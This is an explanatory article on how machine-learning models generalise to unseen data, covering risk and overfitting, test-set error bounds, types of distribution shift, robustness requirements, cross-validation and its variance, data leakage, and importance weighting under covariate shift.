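# Generalisation to unseen data: cross-validation, transfer learning and diverse training as means to robustness

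## What it means to perform well on unseen data

Generalisation is a model's ability to make correct predictions on data not used in its training. For example, a program that reads chest X-rays learns from images that doctors have already diagnosed, but is meant for images that nobody has diagnosed yet. These new images may come from the hospital that supplied the training data, or from another country, an older population or a different make of scanner. A model that does well on new images from the original hospital can do badly on images from other sources.

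Developers have three widely used techniques for improving performance on unseen data. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly fitting it on part of the available data and testing it on the rest. Transfer learning takes a model already trained on a large dataset and continues its training on a smaller one for the intended task. Training on diverse data means collecting examples from many hospitals, cameras or countries, so that less of the data the model is used on differs from its training data. Transfer learning and diverse data change the model itself, whereas cross-validation only measures its performance and so helps only to the extent that developers act on the results.

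### Risk and overfitting

Take a model f that receives an input X, such as an X-ray, and predicts a label Y, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A loss function L puts a cost on each prediction. In the simplest case a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. The cases that the model will meet follow some probability distribution P, which fixes how often each combination of image and diagnosis occurs. The risk of the model is its expected loss on a fresh case from P:

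R(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)], where (X, Y) follows P.

With costs of 0 and 1, the risk is the probability of a mistake. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody knows P. But a developer can compute the training error, which is the average loss over the training examples. The standard term for this average is "empirical risk" (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*). Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) because its aim is to find the model with the lowest empirical risk.

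A low training error is poor evidence of a low risk. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the open online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the extreme case of a program that stores every training image with its label and looks up the answer. If every image is unique, the program has zero training error but can only guess on a new image. Less extreme models overfit when they learn accidental patterns in the sample. If the few pneumonia patients in a small dataset all happened to lie slightly to the left of the frame, using position would lower a model's training error but would not help it diagnose the next patient. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the training error.

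Statistical theory can sometimes put an upper bound on this gap in advance, based on the model's flexibility and the number of training examples. For deep neural networks, these bounds are of little practical use. According to Dive into Deep Learning, they suggest that a developer might need trillions of examples when thousands are enough. Such networks can fit even random labels on large datasets, yet they often generalise well on real problems. Developers therefore train the network first and measure the gap afterwards.

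### Training, validation and test sets

To measure performance on data the model has not seen, developers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit models on the training set and use the validation set to choose between them, for instance to decide how large a network should be or when to stop training. They use the test set only at the end, to measure how well the chosen model performs.

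The validation score cannot replace the test score, because the best of many validation scores is likely to be partly due to chance. Suppose that fifty models all have a true error rate of 10%, that they make their mistakes independently of one another, and that a developer scores each on the same 1,000 images. Chance alone spreads the scores by about one percentage point either way, and the best of the fifty will typically show an error near 8%, even though that model is no better than the others. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, warns that when developers choose the model with the lowest test error, that figure also understates the true error, sometimes substantially.

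Reusing a test set causes the same problem more slowly. A team that reads its test score, adjusts the model and tests again is gradually fitting the model to the test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) found that this can easily lead to overfitting, and proposed a procedure that allows repeated use with statistical guarantees. For a series of benchmark contests, *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends the simpler practice of keeping several test sets and turning each one into a validation set after its round.

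### What a test score guarantees

Suppose that the test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.): each comes separately from the same distribution P. Suppose also that the developer fixed the model before looking at them. The test error is then an average of n independent quantities between 0 and 1, each with an expected value equal to the risk. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far such an average strays from its expected value. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the margin for a held-out set from it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

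|test error − risk| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

Here δ is the chance one accepts of having drawn a misleading sample. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(40) is about 3.69; dividing by 20,000 gives 0.000184, and the square root is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the model errs on 8% of the test images, its risk lies between 6.6% and 9.4% with 95% confidence. The type of model, the number of its parameters and the difficulty of the task do not enter the formula. The number of examples does, and it enters under a square root, so halving the margin takes four times as many. A margin of one point takes about 18,400. (A normal approximation, which Dive into Deep Learning also works through, brings that down to 10,000.)

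Testing several models on the same examples widens the margin of error only slightly, provided that all the models were fixed beforehand. *Sequential Nature of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process* (2022) gives a bound of 2T·exp(−2ε²n) on the probability that at least one of T models has a test error more than ε away from its risk, where n is the number of test examples. With 10,000 test examples, the margin at 95% confidence grows from 1.4 percentage points for one model to 1.8 for twenty and 2.3 for a thousand. The bound does not apply if a developer uses one model's score to design the next, because the new model then depends on the test examples and its losses on them are no longer independent.

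A larger test set narrows the margin, but the guarantee still applies only to P, the distribution that supplied the test examples. If all 10,000 X-rays came from one hospital, the margin of 1.4 points holds for further patients of that hospital, imaged in the same way and during a similar period. The formula gives no information about performance at other hospitals.

### How the data can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data, P_train, and the distribution of the data met in use, P_use. No method can cope with a shift without some assumption about how the two distributions are related. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example in which the photographs stay the same but all cats are now called "dogs" and all dogs "cats". Someone who had only the unlabelled photographs could not detect the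 change. Researchers therefore sort shifts by what changes and what stays fixed.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs differs between training and use, so P_train(X) ≠ P_use(X), while P(Y|X) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on younger patients and then uses it on older ones. A patient of a given age with given readings has the same chance of illness as before, but the training data included few patients of the older ages.

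**Label shift** occurs when P_train(Y) ≠ P_use(Y) but P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a disease may be more common at one hospital than at another but look the same at both.

**Concept shift** occurs when P_train(Y|X) ≠ P_use(Y|X), so that the same input now calls for a different label. Butler and colleagues describe how the clinical definition of sepsis changed from signs of inflammation (Sepsis-2) to signs of failing organs (Sepsis-3), so the same patient record could change from a positive case to a negative one. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of chest X-ray patches that a radiologist would once have labelled bacterial pneumonia but might, after 2020, label COVID-19 pneumonia.

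Terms for these shifts vary more than the notation does. For example, *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) uses "label shift" for a change in P(Y|X), which most authors call concept shift.

Real changes in data also tend to combine several types of shift. Butler and colleagues consider such mixtures more common than not in healthcare, and they use a hypothetical case to show how one can mislead. A sepsis model passes cross-validation at the hospital that built it but fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently and apply the usual correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new patients. This hardly helps, because the second hospital uses different monitors. The same patient produces different readings there, so the relation between readings and sepsis has changed as well as the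 distribution of readings. The investigators needed to calibrate the measurements.

In any of these categories, the new data may contain the same groups as the training data in different proportions, or they may come from a new domain, meaning a source with its own distribution that the training data did not include. If only the proportions change, a developer who knows the model's error in each group can calculate the new overall error. For example, if a model errs on 5% of patients under 65 and 20% of older patients, its overall error is 8% at a hospital where 80% of patients are under 65, and 15.5% where only 30% are. As long as the error within each group stays the same, the overall error cannot exceed the worst group's 20%, whatever the proportions. The developer cannot do this calculation for a new domain, because the model's error there has not been measured. Reweighting the training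 data also fails, because no weight can make up for patients who are missing from the data altogether.

Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that ran into this problem while developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The company had samples from sick patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. A test set drawn from the same samples would have confirmed this result with a narrow margin of error. But the blood test was meant for older men, and the data included no healthy older men.

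### The same model at two prevalences

Even the mildest of these changes can affect how far a model's output can be trusted. For example, a diagnostic model might have 90% sensitivity (it raises an alarm for 90% of ill patients) and 90% specificity (it raises no alarm for 90% of healthy ones). If 20% of patients at a specialist clinic have the disease, then out of 1,000 patients, the model raises an alarm for 180 of the 200 who are ill and 80 of the 800 who are healthy. So 180 of the 260 alarms, or 69%, are correct.

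The same model might then be used in a general screening programme where 2% of people have the disease. Of 1,000 people, 20 are ill and 18 of them trigger an alarm, while 98 of the 980 healthy people trigger a false one. Only 18 of the 116 alarms are correct, about 16%, so a doctor who had learned at the clinic to trust the alarms would be wrong about most of them. The model's overall error rate is still 10%, as it was at the clinic, so a developer who tracked only that figure would not notice the problem.

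This is pure label shift, and the arithmetic holds only if the data from ill people look similar in both places, which they often don't. Butler and colleagues point out that hospital patients tend to be sicker than those who visit a family doctor. A model trained on advanced cases may also miss more of the early ones, in which case sensitivity would fall along with prevalence.

### Robustness as a requirement

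"Generalises well" is too vague for an engineer or a regulator to check. It becomes a robustness requirement when someone states a level of performance and the range of conditions over which the model must maintain it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method for building the safety case of a machine-learning component, calls for both. Its sample requirements include detecting any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and performing as required across a defined range of lighting. In automated driving, the range of conditions is called the operational design domain. It covers the roads, weather, times of day and other circumstances in which the system has to work properly (*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, 2026).

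Definitions of robustness are hard to use when they don't specify a range of conditions. ISO/IEC 24029, an international standard on neural networks, describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no system could demonstrate. The European Union's AI Act is worded even more loosely. With the Act in mind, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that one must always specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and against which changes.

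Stating the range also changes the test, because the developer has to test each condition separately. Imagine a detector that finds 97% of people by day and 65% by night. If nine tenths of the test images show daylight, its average is 93.8%, which exceeds the 93% in the sample requirement, but the detector is still unfit for night use. Each condition also needs its own images, and 1,000 night images give a margin of 4.3 points by Hoeffding's bound. The number of conditions grows quickly when they are combined. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, counted 108 feasible combinations of the problems that a car's camera can develop through use, such as scratches, dirt and knocks. A margin of 1.4 points for every combination would require more than a million test images, even without varying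 the light or temperature.

"Robustness" has a second meaning in machine learning: resistance to deliberately altered inputs. For example, an attacker can make a model give a wrong answer by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Tamponi and colleagues distinguish this adversarial robustness from natural robustness, the subject here, which concerns changes that arise on their own, such as noise, weather or a new scanner. The two require different tests, and their importance depends on the use. A self-driving car needs protection against attackers, but an epidemiologist's forecast of the spread of a virus may not.

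*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, in a discussion of railway systems, that researchers also often define robustness one input at a time. By this definition, a model is robust on an input if none of a specified set of alterations to that input changes its output. A model that answers "healthy" to every X-ray would therefore be perfectly robust, but it would fail a requirement in the engineer's sense, because its answers must also be right. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) proposes a single limit on the probability of failure, covering both fragile responses to abnormal inputs and ordinary mistakes on new ones. On that view, a failure on an abnormal input usually means that the developers described the operating conditions too narrowly.

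## Cross-validation since 1974

Setting aside a separate test set leaves less data for training. With 100,000 labelled X-rays a developer can spare 10,000, but a small medical study may have only 100 records. If its developer sets 20 aside, the model learns from 80, and by Hoeffding's bound a test on 20 records has a margin of error of 30 percentage points. Setting 50 aside narrows the margin to 19 points but leaves only half the data for training. Cross-validation avoids much of this trade-off by using every record for both training and testing, though it never tests a model on a record that model learned from.

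### From one split to many

Statisticians were splitting their data long before cross-validation took its present form. *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (Stone, 1974) traces the history to 1931, when Larson randomly divided the data from an educational study to measure how much accuracy a regression formula lost on people whose data had not been used to fit it. In 1941 Horst found a similar drop when predicting success in marriage, and its size depended strongly on how he had built the predictor. In the 1960s, statisticians working on classification began to leave out a single record, fit on the rest, test on the omitted record, and repeat this for every record. Stone credits the first clear general description to Mosteller and Tukey, who wrote in 1968 that the procedure "squeezes the data almost dry".

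Geisser (1975), in *Predictivism and Sample Reuse*, wrote that a single split is useful only with a fairly large number of records, and that it seems inefficient because it does not extract all the information in them. Leaving out each record in turn gives as many test errors as there are records, but Geisser warned that these errors depend on one another because the same data are used repeatedly.

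Stone and Geisser independently took a further step, which was to use the left-out records to choose a predictor as well as to assess one. Both worked through a simple case. Suppose that someone wants to predict the next value in a series of N measurements with mean m and standard deviation s, and had a prior guess g before seeing any of them. The prediction is a mixture, a·m + (1 − a)·g. Choosing the weight a that best fits the sample always gives a = 1, because no other constant fits a sample as well as its own mean. Choosing the weight that best predicts each measurement from the others gives

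a = (t² − 1) / (t² + 1/(N − 1)), where t = √N·(m − g)/s,

or a = 0 if t² is below 1. With 25 measurements, a mean of 12, a standard deviation of 5 and a guess of 10, t is 2 and a is about 0.74, so the prediction is 11.5. If the mean were 10.8, t would be 0.8 and the prediction would stay at 10. The left-out records thus show how far to trust the sample, which the fit to the sample itself cannot show.

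Stone preferred "assessment" to "validation", which he thought had "a ring of excessive confidence about it", but the method became known as cross-validation.

### K-fold cross-validation

Leaving out one record at a time requires as many fits as there are records. Most developers now leave out larger groups, in a procedure called K-fold cross-validation:

1. Shuffle the records and divide them into K equal parts, called folds.
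2. Set the first fold aside and fit the model from scratch on the other K − 1 folds.
3. Count the model's errors on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other folds, so that every record serves as a test case once.
5. Add up the errors and divide by the number of records. The result is the cross-validation estimate.
6. Fit the model once more on all the records. This last model is the one for use.

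For example, a developer with 100 records might use five folds of 20, training each of five models on 80 records and testing it on the other 20. If the models make 3, 5, 2, 6 and 4 errors, that is 20 errors in 100 predictions, so the estimated error rate is 20%. The error rates of the individual folds range from 10% to 30%, and a single split could have given any of them.

The usual margin of error treats the 100 results as independent. The standard error is then √(0.2 × 0.8 / 99) = 0.040, or 4.0 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 12% to 28%. Another common formula divides the standard deviation of the five folds' rates, 7.9 points, by √5, which gives 3.5 points. Both formulas wrongly assume that the results are independent, so both standard errors are naive.

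The estimate also describes models trained on 80 records, while the final model is trained on all 100. More data usually help, so 20% is probably a little too pessimistic. Stone considered this conservatism a minor drawback for a more realistic assessment. If one class is rare, the developer can also stratify the folds, giving each fold about the same proportion of every class. Otherwise a fold might contain no ill patients.

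### Leave-one-out and the least-squares shortcut

When K equals the number of records, each fold contains a single record and the procedure is called leave-one-out. Each model trains on all but one record, so the performance estimate is the least pessimistic. But the procedure trains one model per record, so a neural network that takes a day to train would need 100 days for 100 records.

Linear regression by least squares needs only one fit. Let ŷᵢ be the fitted value for record i when the model learns from all the records, and eᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ its residual. The leverage hᵢ is the amount by which ŷᵢ rises when yᵢ rises by one unit. The error that the model would make on record i after learning only from the others is

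yᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ = eᵢ / (1 − hᵢ).

To see why, we can replace yᵢ with ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎, the value the other records predict for record i, and fit again on all the records. The fit is the same as the one without record i, because the altered record lies on it and adds nothing to the sum of squares. So changing the outcome from yᵢ to ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ changes the fitted value from ŷᵢ to ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎. By the definition of leverage, ŷᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ = hᵢ(yᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎). Subtracting this from yᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ leaves eᵢ = (1 − hᵢ)(yᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎), which is the formula.

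For a straight line fitted to five points at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the leverage is 0.2 at the middle point and 0.6 at each end. A residual of 2 therefore becomes a leave-one-out error of 2.5 in the middle and 5 at an end. An end point pulls the line towards itself, so its residual is smaller than its error from a line fitted without it.

### Choosing a model and assessing it

Developers often run cross-validation many times to tune a model, for instance to decide how strongly to penalise complexity, and keep the setting with the lowest estimated error. That estimate is too optimistic, for the same reason that the best of many validation scores is. The bias tends to be smaller than with independent scores, because the estimates for related settings come from the same records and usually rise and fall together. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2022) lists several corrections,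 including one that Varma and Simon suggested in 2006.

A more direct remedy is to keep the records that choose the setting apart from the records that assess the result. Stone already described this as a "two-deep" analysis, in which one record stays out for the assessment while a second round of leaving out, among the remaining records, makes the choice. The present name is nested cross-validation. With five outer folds it works as follows:

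1. Set one outer fold aside.
2. Run an ordinary cross-validation on the other four folds for every candidate setting, and pick the best.
3. Fit a model with that setting on all four folds, and count its errors on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for each outer fold, and add up the errors.

With ten candidate settings and four inner folds, each outer fold takes 40 fits to choose a setting and one more to fit the chosen model, so five outer folds take 205 fits. The chosen setting may differ between outer folds, which does no harm because the estimate describes the whole procedure of tuning and then fitting. To get a model for use, the developer applies that procedure once to all the data.

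Nested cross-validation loses this protection if the developer runs it on several recipes and reports the lowest error estimate. The developer has then used the outer folds to choose a recipe, and needs new data to assess that choice.

### Leakage

Besides tuning, developers use the data to fill in missing values, rescale measurements and discard features that look useless. If they do any of this on the full dataset before dividing it, information from the test records reaches the model, which is called leakage.

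An example with pure noise shows how large the effect can be. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman use such an example in their textbook on statistical learning. In a smaller version, 20 patients have diagnoses decided by coin flips, and each patient has 10,000 yes/no features that are also coin flips. No feature has any connection with the diagnosis, so every model has a risk of 50%. But the chance that a given feature agrees with the diagnosis in at least 18 of the 20 patients is 211 in 1,048,576, or 0.02%, so on average about two of the 10,000 features will do so by luck.

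Suppose that a researcher finds one of them by searching the data from all 20 patients, and then runs 5-fold cross-validation on a model that uses only this feature. In each round the model learns from 16 patients that "yes" goes with illness, and applies the rule to the other four. Over the five rounds it makes at most two mistakes, so the estimated error is 10% or less. The researcher's mistake was to use all 20 patients to choose the feature, even though each model was then tested only on patients it had not been fitted to.

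Repeating the search in every round, using only the 16 training patients, fixes this. The winning feature will again agree with nearly all of those 16, but it will still do no better than chance on the other four, so the estimate will be around the correct 50%.

Leakage can take many other forms. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes eight. Some researchers have no test set. Others have duplicate records in both the training and test sets, sometimes because they copied rare cases before splitting the data. A feature can also reveal the answer. One study used blood-pressure medication to predict high blood pressure, but a doctor who knows that a patient takes these drugs can usually infer the condition without a model.

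Random folds also cause leakage when records come in groups. A study of tissue images, for example, put different images of the same patient in the training and test sets, although its claim concerned new patients. Each patient's images should all have been in the same set. Researchers apply the same principle to larger groups when they split data by hospital, place or time.

By 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan had also found 22 reviews, from 17 scientific fields, that reported leakage in a total of 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers by its last update in May 2024. In clinical epidemiology, 48 of 71 papers selected features on the training and test data together. In neuropsychiatry, 53 of 100 papers either had no separate test set or processed the training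 and test sets together.

These totals do not give the share of all research that suffers from leakage. They include only the problems reviewers looked for, and a single review of legal research, which found problems in 156 of 171 papers, supplies almost a quarter of the 648. The definition of leakage is also broad, since it includes test sets that are clean but come from the wrong population. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out that most reviewers read only the papers, so they would have missed errors that appear only in the code. According to AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, the total is probably a vast underestimate, and medicine dominates the list partly because medical researchers check one another's work more often.

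Leakage has also produced false scientific findings. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Several papers in leading political-science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method, but all of these papers contained leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

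### Which model the estimate describes

Even when cross-validation is done correctly and without leakage, it is unclear whether its estimate refers to the risk of the model trained on one particular set of records or to the average risk of all the models that the same method would produce from other training sets of the same size. A hospital about to use a model wants the first figure, while a researcher comparing two methods may prefer the second.

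Bates and colleagues prove that for ordinary least squares, cross-validation estimates the average more accurately than it estimates the risk of the model in hand. They assume a linear relation with normally distributed noise of constant variance, and measure the loss as squared error. Their argument has three steps:

- The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals and the features. The leave-one-out formula shows this directly, because each error is a residual divided by 1 − hᵢ, and the leverages depend only on the features. The same is true for any number of folds.
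- The risk of the fitted model depends only on its coefficients, that is, on how far they lie from the true ones.
- Under the stated assumptions, the coefficients and the residuals are statistically independent once the features are given.

So for given feature values, a low cross-validation estimate is no sign that the sample has produced a better model than usual. If two teams had the same feature values but different random noise in their outcomes, each could estimate its own model's risk just as well from the other's cross-validation result as from its own.

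The distinction between the model in hand and the average one hardly matters when there are few features and many records, because the two models are then very close. It matters more when the number of features is a sizeable fraction of the number of records. The proof covers only least squares without a penalty on complexity. In simulations with logistic regression and with penalised models, Bates and colleagues found that the estimate follows the risk of the model in hand, but weakly.

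A single split has the same limitation if the developer then refits the model on all the data, as many do. Developers can measure the final model's performance directly only on a test set excluded from the final fit, which is a reason to keep one when there are enough records.

### Why the usual margin of error is too small

The standard error of 4.0 points in the earlier example assumed 100 independent results. But any two of the five models share 60 of their 80 training records, and each record is a test case for one model and a training case for the other four. If a few unusual records distort one model, they probably affect the others too.

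Bengio and Grandvalet showed in 2004 that three numbers are enough to describe this dependence, as Bates and colleagues report. Let a₁ be the variance of a single test result, a₂ the covariance of two results from the same fold, and a₃ the covariance of two results from different folds. With n records and K folds, the variance of the cross-validation estimate is

a₁/n + a₂(n/K − 1)/n + a₃(n − n/K)/n.

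The naive formula keeps only the first term. In the example, a₁ is about 0.16, and the variance is 0.0016 + 0.19a₂ + 0.80a₃. If the covariances a₂ and a₃ were both 0.002, a correlation of just over 1%, the variance would be 0.0036 and the standard error 6.0 points instead of 4.0. Because there are so many pairs of records, correlations too weak to notice in any one pair can more than double the variance.

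Estimating the covariances from the data would help, but Bengio and Grandvalet proved that, without further assumptions, no formula can give an unbiased estimate of the variance from a single run of cross-validation. The variance is the expected square of the estimate minus the square of its expected value. One run gives an unbiased estimate of the first term, but an unbiased estimate of the second would require two results known to be uncorrelated, and no two results in a run are known to be.

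Bates and colleagues measured the consequences in a simulation with 90 records and 1,000 features, only four of which were related to the outcome. They fitted a penalised logistic regression to each of 1,000 fresh datasets and used the naive formula to compute a 90% interval each time. These intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time, but they missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to be correct. The discrepancy was smaller on easier problems. With 100 records and 20 features, the intervals missed between 14% and 18% of the time.

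The three statisticians propose a way to widen the intervals. They set one fold aside, run ordinary cross-validation on the others, and compare its estimate with the error on the fold set aside. The squared difference reflects both the inaccuracy of cross-validation and the noise of testing on one small fold, so they subtract an estimate of the noise. They then average over all folds and many random divisions of the data. In a further run of the 90-record simulation, their intervals missed 13% of the time, against 28% for the naive ones, and were about 1.5 times as wide. The procedure requires a lot of computation. As they write it, it takes 100 fits for each division with ten folds, and they used 200 divisions.

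Confusingly, Bates and colleagues call this procedure "nested cross-validation" too. It also has an inner and an outer loop, but it doesn't tune the model. It provides a reliable margin of error for a model whose settings are fixed, whereas nested tuning provides a reliable error estimate when the settings have been tuned.

Repeating cross-validation with new random folds measures only part of the uncertainty in the estimate. All the repetitions use the same records, so the spread between them shows the effect of the shuffling but not how the estimate would change with a different sample of patients, which is usually the larger source of uncertainty. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) shows that for K-fold cross-validation this spread becomes negligible compared with the total uncertainty as the sample grows, provided that the joint effects of several records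 are small.

### How many folds to use

In practice K is often five or ten. The traditional argument against more folds is that they increase variance, because leave-one-out models share almost all their training data, so their errors should be strongly correlated and their average unstable. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) wrote that the low bias of cross-validation "is often paid for by high variability" and recommended an alternative based on the bootstrap, which draws random samples from the data with replacement.

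O'Connell and Speiser reach a different conclusion about the number of folds. They start from the fact that each record affects the estimate in two ways, as a test case and as part of the training data for other test cases. In K-fold cross-validation every record has the same weight in both roles. To first order, meaning up to terms that shrink faster than 1/n, the variance of the estimate is then

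(σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ) / n.

Here σ_V² is the variance due to some records being harder to predict than others, σ_T² measures how much individual training records raise or lower the risk of the models trained on them, and γ is the covariance of the two effects. The naive formula effectively includes only σ_V². The number of folds, K, does not appear in the full formula. More folds increase the overlap between the training sets, but the combined first-order effect of this dependence on the estimate is the same for every K.

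No method of the same general type can have a lower first-order variance than k-fold cross-validation with training sets of the same size. Repeated random splitting does worse because it treats records unequally. With ten separate random splits that each test on 10% of the data, about 35% of the records are never used for testing and about 26% are used more than once. According to the formula in O'Connell and Speiser, this raises the part of the variance due to σ_V² by 90%. Ten-fold cross-validation takes the same number of fits and avoids this increase.

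The result requires the records to be independent draws from one distribution and each fit to depend only on its own training set. The second condition fails, for instance, if the developer sets the penalty on complexity according to the size of the full dataset, because the penalty is then stronger in small training sets. The result also requires the joint effects of several records to be small compared with their separate effects. This is harder to guarantee with few records and many features, where Bates and colleagues found that the naive intervals performed worst. The comparison excludes bootstrap methods that mix training errors with test errors, so it does not rule out the advantage that Efron and Tibshirani reported for the bootstrap.

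O'Connell and Speiser checked their formulas on simulated datasets of 250 to 1,000 records. With second-order terms, the actual variance was between 0.99 and 1.06 times the predicted variance. With first-order terms alone, the predictions were off by as much as 23%. For one common measure of error, the terms that the naive formula omits made up 45% of the first-order variance. All the simulations used one simple learner, a smoother with two input features, so they confirm the algebra but provide little evidence of how well the formulas work for large neural networks.

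For ordinary error rates, the main reason to use five or ten folds rather than more is to save computing time. Variance is a weak reason, since in the simulations with 250 records the variance for two measures of error fell steadily from two folds to leave-one-out. More folds also make the error estimate less pessimistic, because each model trains on more of the data.

The choice of how many folds to use is different for AUROC, a common measure in medicine. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one, so it is calculated by comparing pairs of patients. K-fold cross-validation usually compares only patients in the same fold, because patients in different folds get their scores from different models. With 20 ill and 80 healthy patients there are 1,600 pairs. Five stratified folds compare 320 of them, and ten folds compare 160. O'Connell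 and Speiser show that this loss adds variance, especially for rare diseases, and in their simulations five folds gave a more stable AUROC than ten. A developer can avoid the loss by dividing the ill and the healthy patients into folds separately and holding out every combination of an ill fold and a healthy fold in turn. With five folds of each, this takes 25 fits and compares every pair once.

### Future data from the same distribution

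Bates and colleagues assume that the records are i.i.d. and that future cases come from the same distribution, as do O'Connell and Speiser. The 20% estimate in the 100-record example, like a test score, therefore applies only to the distribution that produced those records.

Shuffling records that all came from one clinic makes this limit hard to notice. It spreads the clinic's peculiarities evenly over the folds, so they appear in both the training and the test data. If the clinic's scanner leaves a mark on images of seriously ill patients, a model can learn to use the mark and will do well on every fold. The sepsis model described earlier could pass cross-validation at its first hospital for the same reason.

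More folds, nested tuning and wider intervals cannot correct for this, since they all reuse the same 100 records. An error estimate of 20% may still be accurate for the first clinic even if the error at a second is 35%.

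## Theories of distribution shift, 2000–2010

Before a second clinic adopts a model, the developer can often get some of that clinic's data without diagnoses. Patients' ages or images from a new scanner are easy to collect, but the diagnoses, which serve as labels, take a doctor's time. Between 2000 and 2010, researchers worked out how far such unlabelled data can help. In their terms, the source is the distribution of the labelled training data, and the target is the distribution of the data on which the model is used.

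### Importance weighting

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. Let ℓ(x) be the model's expected loss on input x, which is then the same in the source and the target. Multiplying and dividing by p_source(x) gives

R_target(f) = Σ p_target(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p_source(x) w(x) ℓ(x) = E_source[w(X) L(f(X), Y)], where w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x).

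The ratio w(x) is the importance weight of x. The target risk is therefore a weighted average of losses on source data, and it can be estimated without target labels. For continuous inputs, p is a density and an integral replaces the sum.

Suppose 90% of a pedestrian detector's training images show daylight and 10% show night, but the car will drive half by day and half by night. The detector gets 2% of day images and 20% of night images wrong. Its source risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, and its target risk is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 for a day image and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a night image. Weighting the source losses gives 0.9 × 5/9 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% = 11%, which equals the target risk.

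Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because a few images determine most of it. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For 1,000 images, 900 taken by day and 100 by night, Σw is 1,000 and Σw² is about 2,778, so the effective sample size is about 360. If only 1% of the images showed night, it would be about 40. The formula assumes that the loss has the same variance for all inputs. This detector's losses vary more at night, where the weights are large, so its weighted error estimate is only about as precise as one from 200 images split evenly between day and night.

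Developers can also use the weights in training, by minimising the weighted average loss. Shimodaira found that, with enough data, this is the best choice if no model in the chosen family matches the true relation, and that equal weights are best if one does. For example, suppose 90% of training inputs are x = 1 and 10% are x = 2, the two are equally common in use, and y always equals x². Fitting y = bx by least squares gives b ≈ 1.31 without weights and b = 1.8 with them, so weighting reduces the mean squared error in use from 1.01 to 0.40. Fitting y = bx² gives b = 1 with or without weights, and if the outcomes were noisy, weights would only make this fit less stable.

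The method fails when the target contains inputs that the source never has. If all the training images show daylight but half the target images show night, each day image gets a weight of 0.5, and the weight of a night image is 0.5/0, which is undefined. A detector that errs on 2% of day images and 20% of night images then has a weighted error of 1% but a target risk of 11%. One warning sign is that the weights average 0.5 instead of 1, because half of the target is missing from the source. Many developers rescale their weights to average 1, which hides this sign and raises the estimate only to 2%. The start-up with no blood samples from healthy older men had the same problem.

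In practice the developer must also estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier on equal numbers of source and target inputs to estimate the probability c(x) that x came from the target. If the classifier is accurate, c(x) = p_target(x) / (p_target(x) + p_source(x)), so w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x)). For a night image in the first example, c is 0.5/0.6 and the weight is 5. Small errors matter most where c is close to 1, since raising c from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the weight, from 49 to 99.

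### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation estimates the source risk, so under covariate shift it can favour the wrong model. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed multiplying each left-out record's loss by its importance weight. The identity for the target risk applies to that record because the model was not trained on it. With leave-one-out, the estimate's expected value is exactly the target risk of a model trained on one fewer record. The proof holds for any model, training method and loss function, but assumes the weights are finite and known.

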